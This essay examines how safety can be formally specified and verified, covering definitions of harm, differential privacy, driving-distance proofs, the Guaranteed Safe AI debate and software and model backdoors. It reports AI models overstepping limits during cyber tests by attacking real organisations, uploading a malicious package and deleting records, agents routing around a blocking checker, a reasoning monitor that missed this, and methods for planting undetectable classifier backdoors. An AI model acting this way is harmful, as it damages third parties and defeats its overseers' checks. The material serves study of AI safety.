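Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm and treatment 2 causes a harm of 10%, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. The researchers say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, but an AI system that considers only survival rates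 can't distinguish the two.

A default also handles omission. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, keeping them does no harm. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. To handle pre-emption, the definition must also specify which causal routes count. If only Alice's direct effect on Bob counts, we compare the actual world with one where she doesn't steal his clubs and Eve still leaves him alone, as she actually did. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so Alice harmed him by stealing them.

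Two more stories show why someone has to choose the routes. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. Many people think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first story. But the same equations describe both stories, so no formula that takes only the equations as input can give both verdicts.

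In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms a person if she ends up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their definition of cause lets some facts stay as they actually were when considering the alternative, so it handles pre-emption without a separate choice of routes. The default level can differ between places. A waiter who gets no tip falls below it in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in much of Europe.

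Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the usual medicine is the default action, the doctor did no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default here should be no treatment. That gives the right verdict, but it requires people to know which verdict they want before they can choose the default.

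Proponents of one definition of harm offer a counterexample to a rival definition, in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. Had the officer attempted the rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The rival definition allows a comparison with a case where the officer attempts the rescue and the second sniper doesn't shoot, so it concludes that the officer harmed a man he could not have saved. Definitions of causation are themselves disputed. According to *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026), philosophers reject a definition if it gives the wrong verdict on even one of a list of standard examples.

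Even with an agreed definition, people can disagree about the model. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures its owner, Bob. If the model contains only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car caused an injury but prevented a worse one. Bob says he would have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added as a third action, and he is right about his driving, hitting the fence is harmful in the strictest sense. Applying the definition shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right.

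Some statisticians reject counterfactual definitions because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. In the earlier example, trials of both treatments would show survival rising from 50% to 80%. Those figures fit any rate of harm from 0 to 20%, depending on how many of the patients who died with treatment would have lived without it. The claim that treatment 1 is harmless therefore rests on an assumption that such trials can't test.

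Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that minimising the probability of such harm can lead in a circle. They rank the outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and compare three invented options:

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
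| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics, so the comparisons form a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer an interventionist definition, under which a treatment harms if it lowers average well-being. Ranking treatments by average well-being can't produce a circle, and trials can supply the data. But this definition can't distinguish a treatment that kills some patients from one that fails to save them, and the counterfactual definition was introduced to draw that distinction.

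The circle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison. With one fixed default, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives each option a single number, so the options can be ranked without a circle, but the choice of default then matters even more. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. An AI system in charge of a hospital ward could satisfy it by ignoring every patient, much as a sorting program could satisfy a weak specification by returning an empty list.

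### Terms that match nothing in the model

A model's ontology, in the strict sense, is the list of things it represents. A specification can refer only to things on that list, and the list may change. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, in which case its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

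The paper tests a possible remedy on a small example. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four places until it learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. An algorithm searches for the translation between old and new places that lets the four-place and five-place models best predict each other's movements and observations. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

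If the goal had been the second place from the left, the same translation would give full marks for the new second place and about half marks for the middle one. Only the programmers can say whether they would want that. de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. Defining the goal by what the agent perceives would avoid the problem, since its sensors stay the same. But an agent with such a goal may manipulate its own sensors.

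With a learned model, the mismatch can exist from the start, because the model's states may be long lists of numbers, none of which corresponds to "consent". A specification of consent then has to use something the model does represent, such as a click on "I agree", so the resulting theorem is about clicks rather than consent.

A definition can also stop fitting the concept it was meant to capture. In an example from *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), an AI assistant must get its users' approval before it acts. Over time, they come to trust it so much that they approve actions they would once have refused. Their approval no longer shows that they chose freely, but the assistant still meets a definition based on approval. Spizzirri thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for narrow tools but not for increasingly autonomous systems. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so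 they don't show how quickly definitions go out of date.

### Differential privacy

"Privacy" looks as contested as "fairness", yet researchers who study how to publish statistics safely have largely settled on one definition. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Let M be an algorithm that takes a dataset and publishes a partly random result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of results,

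P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

With a small ε, nobody can learn much from the result about whether a particular person's record was in the data or what it contained.

A survey about drug use can achieve this with coins. Each person flips one in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person uses drugs, but the survey can still estimate how many people do. If 35% of people say "yes", about 20% are drug users, because 1/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.35.

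Like definitions of harm, the definition compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. But here people can easily agree on the default, and both sides of the comparison can be calculated without a model of the world because M is a known program. The guarantees also add up, so two results with ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy at worst ε₁ + ε₂. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* mentions a definition of fairness that lacks this kind of property, so a system made of fair components can be unfair.

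Agreement required leaving out much of what people mean by privacy. Suppose a differentially private study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then charges a smoker more. The guarantee doesn't protect him, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data. The guarantee is also weaker for facts that people share. If four relatives' answers all reveal the same inherited condition, the ratio in the coin survey rises from 3 to 3⁴ = 81. The definition doesn't address whether anyone should have collected the data, and somebody still has to choose ε. At ε = 10, the permitted ratio is about 22,000, so the theorem guarantees almost no privacy.

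### Deliberation

If no single definition is correct, the people affected by the system could choose one. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language that developers use to train a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own list. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes meetings in which participants define "freedom" for the AI system under review and then judge whether the system constrains or enables it. The aim is to record the arguments and, where possible, reach consensus. Neither process produces a formula, so someone would still have to translate the outcome into one.

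In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record disagreement in a national AI constitution, with Denmark as their example. The deliberating body marks each provision as settled, contested or, if it deliberately leaves the matter open, underdetermined. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. For a contested provision, the document contains a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing. The same body drafts all of them so that the minority's text isn't worse.

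Somebody has to design the process before anyone has authorised them to. Beltoft and colleagues accept this criticism and ask designers to be open about their mandate. In *Deciding how to respond*, for example, the organisers tell participants at the outset that two kinds of freedom will represent the system's effect on society, which puts anyone who cares more about equality at a disadvantage. Spizzirri objects that agreeing on principles doesn't settle cases, since a principle like "be helpful and harmless" leaves somebody else to resolve the conflict between the two.

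There is little evidence yet on how well such a process would withstand sabotage. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people with good intentions held 75% of the seats on the deliberating body. The simulation involved no real citizens, and organisers of a real process can't know who has good intentions when they fill the seats.

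A contested provision of the constitution gives a developer two or more formal statements to prove instead of one. If the statements are compatible, the developer can try to prove them all and give each group the guarantee it asked for. If they exclude each other, as predictive parity and error rate balance usually do, the developer has to choose one, and the constitution records which groups' definitions were not chosen.

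## What must "this action is safe" say about the rest of the world?

People who agree on a definition of harm still have to work out what an action could lead to. When an AI agent sends an email or changes a setting on a pump, the outcome depends on machines and people the agent's developers have never seen. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between specification and code, which a proof can close, from the gap between specification and the world. Most of what people mean by "this action is safe" concerns the second gap.

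### An unknown bug on somebody else's server

Take a program that controls two motors. An engineer can prove that it never runs them at the same time in opposite directions, because the program itself issues every command to them. Now suppose the program also connects to the internet, and the engineer wants to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere, such as one still running MySQL 5.1.32. A first try at φ is:

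For every server S and every sequence of messages m that the program can send, m does not make S misbehave.

Read literally, this claim is false for any program that sends messages. "Every server" includes servers that nobody has built yet, and for any message, somebody could build a server that crashes on receiving it. So φ has to be restricted to existing servers, and the model M must then include the code of all of them, in the versions and with the settings their owners currently use. Defining "misbehave" also requires a formal specification of what each server should do, and most servers don't have one.

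The engineer could forbid the program to send any messages. It would be easy to prove that a program obeys this rule, but, as with the empty list, a useless program would satisfy it. The engineer could instead allow only messages that the database's manual permits, but some bugs appear after a sequence of ordinary requests that all follow the manual.

The reverse claim, that no server can make the program misbehave, is much easier to handle. The engineer assumes the server can send anything and proves that the program behaves properly for every possible input. The theorem then covers servers that nobody has seen, so the words "for every server", which made the first claim impossible to prove, make this result stronger. Engineers can therefore hope to prove that software resists attack, but not that it harms nothing else.

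Software is also the easier case, because a server follows exact rules and anybody with a copy can run it again and get the same crash, which is impossible with a river or a patient.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met this difficulty when he tried to write everyday knowledge in logic. In a 1980 paper he considered the rule that a person can use a rowing boat to cross a river. The rule holds only if the boat does not leak and has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However many conditions the rule lists, a reader can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

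His example is about whether an action will work, while a safety claim is about what else the action will do. Logicians often treat side effects separately, as the ramification problem, but in a safety claim each possible side effect becomes a qualification. For example, opening a valve is safe unless somebody is working on the pipe, the tank below is already full, or the alarm that should report a full tank is broken.

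McCarthy's remedy was to write one catch-all condition instead of a list:

For every boat x, if x is not abnormal, then x can cross the river.

The reasoner then assumes that nothing is abnormal beyond what the known facts require. If nobody has mentioned a leak, it assumes there is none, and it withdraws its conclusion if somebody later reports one. McCarthy called this method circumscription, and people reason in much the same way when they get into a boat.

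A proof checker such as Lean's can't withdraw a theorem like this, because a statement that follows from a set of assumptions still follows after someone adds a new fact. The list of assumptions, A, must therefore include "nothing is abnormal" from the start. If the boat leaks, the theorem remains valid but doesn't apply to that boat. The practical questions are whether anyone can make A short and whether anyone can check it.

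### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does this well for one part of driving. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. They accepted that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others can't escape a driver who swerves into it. They required instead that an automated car never cause an accident, and they defined this with a few rules of conduct, one of which sets a minimum distance to the car in front.

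Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The front car may brake at any rate up to b_f. The rear car needs a reaction time ρ, during which it may even be speeding up at a rate a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The required distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose two cars, one behind the other, are both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car starts braking at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a 1-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 m to stop, while the front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m. The rear car is never slower than the front car, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped. A starting gap of 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m is therefore enough to prevent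 a collision.

This is a real theorem about safety, and a machine can check it. It succeeds because the assumptions have already dealt with the road, the tyres, the brakes and the other driver. In the table, the gap stays at 62.6 m and one assumption at a time turns out to be false:

| What actually happens | Gap needed | Shortfall | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 62.6 m | none | no collision |
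| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m | 5.0 m | 23 km/h |
| The reaction takes 1.5 seconds | 83.4 m | 20.8 m | 46 km/h |
| On a wet road, the rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 84.7 m | 22.0 m | 41 km/h |
| The front car hits a wall and stops dead | 87.6 m | 25.0 m | 51 km/h |

The last row also suggests a way to remove the proof's reliance on the figure of 8 m/s². At 72 km/h, a car that always stays 87.6 m behind the car in front is safe however hard that car brakes. But this gap is 25 m longer, and in dense traffic other drivers would move into it.

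RSS reduces the disagreement to a handful of numbers. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, and a regulator who thinks 8 m/s² is too low can ask for 10. Following another car is unusually easy to reduce to numbers because only two objects matter, the physics is simple, and the danger can come from only one direction.

### "No internet access"

Some assumptions look too obvious to check. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic reported on July 30 that the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

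Nobody had tried to prove anything about these tests, but suppose somebody had tried to prove that no command in them could affect an outside machine. The assumptions in A would have included "There is no internet connection", which makes the proof trivial because no route leads out. The model's commands would have met the specification under that assumption and still done damage.

Anthropic described what happened in a longer assessment in September 2026. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The command that carried out the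 PyPI attack would have harmed nobody if sent to a simulated repository, so its safety depended on a network setting that appears nowhere in the command.

The wrong setting only partly explains the attacks. In July, Anthropic said it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it no longer makes that claim so strongly. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When researchers restarted it from points midway through the test and made this evidence clearer, it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part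 of the exercise.

One safeguard is to monitor whether the assumptions still hold. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Such a monitor gets its evidence about the world from the system it checks. If something other than the model had made one test connection to an outside address before each run, it would probably have exposed the fault.

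### Safe steps and unsafe plans

Suppose all the assumptions hold and a gatekeeper checks every action before the agent takes it. The agent is an office assistant that is allowed to read a patient's file and to send an email to an outside address. If it reads the file and then sends the email, it can leak the file. No predicate Safe(a) that depends only on the single action a can permit both actions and also forbid the combination.

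The repair is to add the current state s, including what the agent has already done, and to use Safe(s, a). The engineer then looks for a set G of acceptable states with two properties:

1. The starting state is in G.
2. From every state in G, every permitted action leads to another state in G.

By induction, no plan made of permitted actions can leave G, however long it is. RSS uses this kind of argument, where G is the set of states in which cars keep their distance. G is much harder to find for an office assistant, because s has to record everything about the past that could matter later. Deciding what to record raises the qualification problem again.

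These two properties do not ensure that the agent gets anything done. The gatekeeper might let an agent cancel a passenger's flight and then block every remaining way to book a new one. The agent would then be stuck in a state that counts as safe even though the passenger has no flight.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of agents built on language models. They judge such systems by the safe success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property along the way. In one study, agents carried out transactions in a test called τ-Bench while a checker blocked 94% of their unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes when the checker stopped them. This loss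 is called the "verifier tax".

A checker that stops 94% of unsafe actions can still fail often if a blocked agent keeps trying. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that learns from each refusal could do better.

The 5% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. It comes from a single study, which Dantas and colleagues consider at moderate risk of bias and want to see independently replicated. They also graded the certainty of the field's nine main claims on a scale borrowed from medicine. Seven got the lowest grade, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The argument about the patient's file doesn't depend on these numbers. It gives a reason to expect some gap between safe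 actions and safe plans, but not a reason to expect one this large.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a general architecture for checking what a powerful AI system does before it affects anything. Nora Ammann, who works on the British research programme Safeguarded AI, summarises and defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system never acts on the world directly. It proposes an output, and three components decide what happens next:

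- The world model describes what could happen as a result of the output.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification.

After deployment, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If the two disagree, a simpler backup system takes over.

The world model only has to bound what can happen, not predict it exactly. Let W(s, a) be the set of all states the model allows after action a in state s. If the real next state always belongs to W(s, a), the model is a sound overapproximation, and the verifier only has to check that every state in W(s, a) meets φ. In Ammann's example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate without being exact. Similarly, RSS assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², so nobody has to predict exactly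 how hard it will brake.

Ammann's full version also allows uncertainty about probabilities, so a verifier could prove, for example, that the chance of a bad outcome is at most 1%. This answers a common complaint that the proposal promises a failure rate of zero, but it doesn't settle how useful such a bound would be.

### Can the model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson, the critic whom Ammann quotes most often, objects that such guarantees concern only a simplified, approximate picture of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that no bug would make the software for its 2021 Mars landing fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software.

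Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model but replies that a sound model is enough, meaning one for which the real next state always belongs to W(s, a). The logic is correct, but no proof checker can establish that a model is sound in this sense, because that is a claim about the open world. Engineers can measure how a car's brakes perform and leave a margin for error. For the unknown bug in the database, the only set certain to contain the real outcome is the set of all possible outcomes, which would force the verifier to reject every message. Sound overapproximation therefore helps most where people already know roughly how wrong their model could be.

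Steve Omohundro, who together with the physicist Max Tegmark has argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI, is more optimistic about models. He points out that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has tested models and design rules that connect to those laws. Researchers are starting to write some of this in Lean. He also says nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems that they can verify.

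His point about design is well supported, since seL4 is such a system. His point about physics is weaker. Knowing the laws that govern every particle in a pump doesn't let anyone calculate how the pump will behave. Engineers use approximations suited to one kind of problem, fill in measured values, and overbuild to allow for the remaining uncertainty. These methods work very well, but they produce estimates with margins, and someone still has to judge whether a margin is wide enough.

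Dickson adds that even perfect laws are useless without data on the starting state. In 2024, researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and needed 1.4 petabytes to store the data. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require complete data. An upper limit on how full a tank is now, for example, is enough to prove that it won't overflow. This works if small uncertainties about the starting state stay small, but in chaotic systems they grow. Ammann accepts this and says the approach suits well-understood fields where chaos doesn't dominate.

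### DNA made to order

The two sides come closest to a concrete test with machines that synthesise DNA. One side hopes to build a machine with a proof that it never makes anything harmful. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it for years inside a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, the leading simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

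Ammann replies that nobody has to predict the illness, because a virus has to enter human cells to infect anybody. One could model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. The model would only need to cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair could let the virus in, it can't infect people. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but it would never pass a virus that can infect people.

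This is a much smaller task than simulating a body. A coronavirus has about 30 proteins and human cells have very roughly 3,000 kinds of surface protein, which makes some 90,000 pairs. Ammann concedes that the full plan is still too hard for current capabilities. A proof would also show only "cannot enter a human cell", which is a narrower claim than "harmless". A gene for a toxin that acts outside cells could pass the check, and so could a virus that destroys wheat. Excluding each of these requires another clause in φ, and McCarthy's reader can always think of another case to exclude.

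An even narrower claim needs no biology. A manufacturer could prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, together with close variants, if "close" is defined exactly, for example as a maximum number of changed letters. This is a claim about strings of letters, and verification tools can handle it today. Its weakness is that the list contains only dangers already identified.

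### Time limits, open settings and the machine itself

Dickson expects that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough, and describes pairing an advanced AI controller with a simple backup that can be trusted to return the system to safety from certain states, called recoverable. Before each step, the verifier checks only whether the system will stay in the recoverable states for the next two steps. If it won't, the backup takes over at once. This is the same induction as before, with the recoverable states as G, so looking two steps ahead is enough to protect the system for as long as it runs. The method should suit a drone that can always land, but it doesn't help with sending an email, because the backup can't undo that.

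The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann also quotes, makes the broader objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would need a perfect measure of what its makers don't know. Ammann answers that a specification doesn't have to define safety as a whole. For a particular plant, it only has to list the states the plant must not enter, such as a pressure above some limit. I take this as a concession more than a refutation, since "the pressure stays below the limit" is provable because it leaves out the rest of the world.

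Anybody can check a theorem about prime numbers, but a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser also has to know that it describes the machine on the bench, with the same wiring and no hidden changes. A user of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to one system, and acknowledges that people then have to trust the hardware that does this, which makes it part of the trusted base.

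Another worry is that a very capable AI system could hide something harmful inside a solution that passes every check. Ammann would guard against this by requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that passes. The system can then only give that solution or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, and for those Ammann would settle for a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

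### Where the two sides agree

Dickson and Ammann disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Dickson doubts that anyone will ever prove that a chatbot never misinforms. Ammann also considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and for problems that depend on what individual people decide to do. Ammann recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains, and software and hardware security. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer.

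Omohundro has narrowed the claim in a similar way. Asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he is focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. An untrusted AI system would submit a design or an action together with a proof, and a trusted system would check the proof before using the design or action. This would not stop a hostile AI system from building up resources outside the protected infrastructure, which Omohundro agrees is a potentially huge problem.

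Dickson and Ammann still differ on how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to get better at proofs but not at models and specifications, at least not before AI systems were already too dangerous. When Ammann replied, the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has since gone far beyond that. Ammann also expects AI assistants to draft world models and search for surprising cases that a specification has missed, while people stay able to read and correct the result. Success at proofs is little evidence that AI will do this well, because a proof checker can determine exactly whether each attempt is correct, and no such check exists for whether a model fits the world.

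### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds the Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directs it. The programme had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that would use its modelling and verification tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency called off the selection shortly before applications closed. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so he now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive without it. He had already concluded that the programme would more likely than not have chosen no team.

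ARIA decided to expand the toolkit instead. The original target was computer control of physical systems. The new one also includes software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple gives two reasons. First, if AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. Second, people will need tools for overseeing AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own.

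ARIA says that its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, but its new leading example is one that Dickson could accept: a formally verified firewall for the connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. These connections once had their own wires and now use the internet. A firewall forwards or drops each packet of data it receives, so its specification can be about things that the program itself handles, as seL4's is. A proof could establish that only permitted packets get through, but it would not rule out a permitted packet triggering an unknown bug in the server behind the firewall, because that depends on the server.

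## What would it mean to prove that code or a model has no backdoor?

A login routine handles only names, passwords and sessions, so a proof about it doesn't need a model of the outside world. Suppose the routine accepts either the user's password on file or a certain fixed string. The string is a maintenance password, a documented if risky feature, if the manual tells the server's owner that repair technicians use it, and a backdoor if the manual leaves it out. The code is identical in both cases, so no predicate that takes only the code as input can be true in one case and false in the other.

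Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to something privileged. A backdoor has four parts that an analyst can look for in the code. In the login routine, the input source is the password prompt, the trigger is the comparison with the fixed string, the payload is the jump past the normal check, and the privileged state is the open session. But the definition also requires that the developer intended the backdoor, that the actual system contains it, and that the user does not expect it. The manual changes only what the user expects. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism must pass three tests to count as a backdoor, for intent, consent and access, and the first two depend on facts about people.

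### Three formal versions

One way to formalise the claim is to compare the routine P with a reference specification R:

For every user u and password p, P(u, p) = R(u, p).

If R allows only the password on file, the fixed string is a counterexample to the claim that P satisfies R. If R also allows the fixed string, P satisfies R. Documenting the fixed string therefore amounts to adding it to R.

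Testing would almost never find the counterexample. There are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ strings of 16 letters and digits, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 1.5 trillion years. A proof has to account for every branch of the code, so it fails at the extra comparison however long the string is. But R has to be complete, and while seL4 has a complete specification, most software doesn't. R must also cover everything the owner cares about, since a routine can give the right answer to every login and still send a copy of each password to a stranger.

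A shorter specification lists bad states and requires that no input leads to one. For the login routine, the list might contain "a session is open and nobody has entered the password on file". That entry rules out the maintenance password without describing everything else the routine does. It still allows the routine to publish the whole password file when somebody logs in as "guest9". The owner can add that to the list, but an attacker who has read the list will choose a bad behavior that isn't on it.

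The third version is that nobody inserted a backdoor on purpose, which is a claim about the programmer's intent. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking for evidence of intent in the records of who changed the code and when. Such evidence is often ambiguous, and manufacturers describe many backdoors as accidents or leftover debugging functions. Some backdoors are also bugs. A programmer can leave out a check on the length of the input by mistake or on purpose, and in either case an attacker can use a long input to overwrite memory and take control.

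A buyer who wants a secure server doesn't need to know which of them wrote it. A proof of either of the first two versions rules out the faults it covers, whether they are deliberate or accidental. Intent matters to a court assigning blame, or to someone deciding whether to trust the same author again.

### Thompson's compiler

A running program can have a backdoor even if someone has proved that its source code has none. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a C compiler, the program that translates C source code into machine instructions. When the altered compiler recognised the source of the Unix login command, it produced a version that also accepted a password known to Thompson.

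Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the output. He could then compile the altered source once, install the resulting binary and delete both alterations from the source. Whenever somebody used that binary to recompile the clean source, the new binary contained both alterations. The login command stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

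A later countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. The defender uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If compilation is deterministic and the installed binary faithfully corresponds to its source, the final binary matches the installed one bit for bit. A match shows that the installed binary corresponds to the source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick, but somebody still has to check the source. The proof that connects seL4's C code to its binary also removes the need to trust the compiler. Thompson pointed out that the same attack works at lower levels, down to processor microcode, and seL4's proofs assume that the hardware is correct.

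The weights of a trained model are like a binary without readable source code. The closest thing to their source code is the training program, together with the data and random numbers it used.

### Undetectable backdoors in trained models

A model has no complete reference specification either, since people train models for tasks they can't specify. Researchers therefore compare a suspect model with the one that honest training would have produced. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell Snoogle's classifier from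 an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a bank cannot detect it just by submitting applications and seeing the answers. Snoogle can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. Snoogle adds a routine that reads one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's decision if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However,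 a bank that reads the code may notice the signature checker.

White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the bank also receives all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of them adds up cosines and says "yes" if the total is positive:

h(x) = sign( w₁ cos 2π(g₁·x + b₁) + … + wₘ cos 2π(gₘ·x + bₘ) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. Snoogle runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, each gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, so the total changes sign and the decision flips. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as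 certain lattice problems that much of the newest cryptography relies on.

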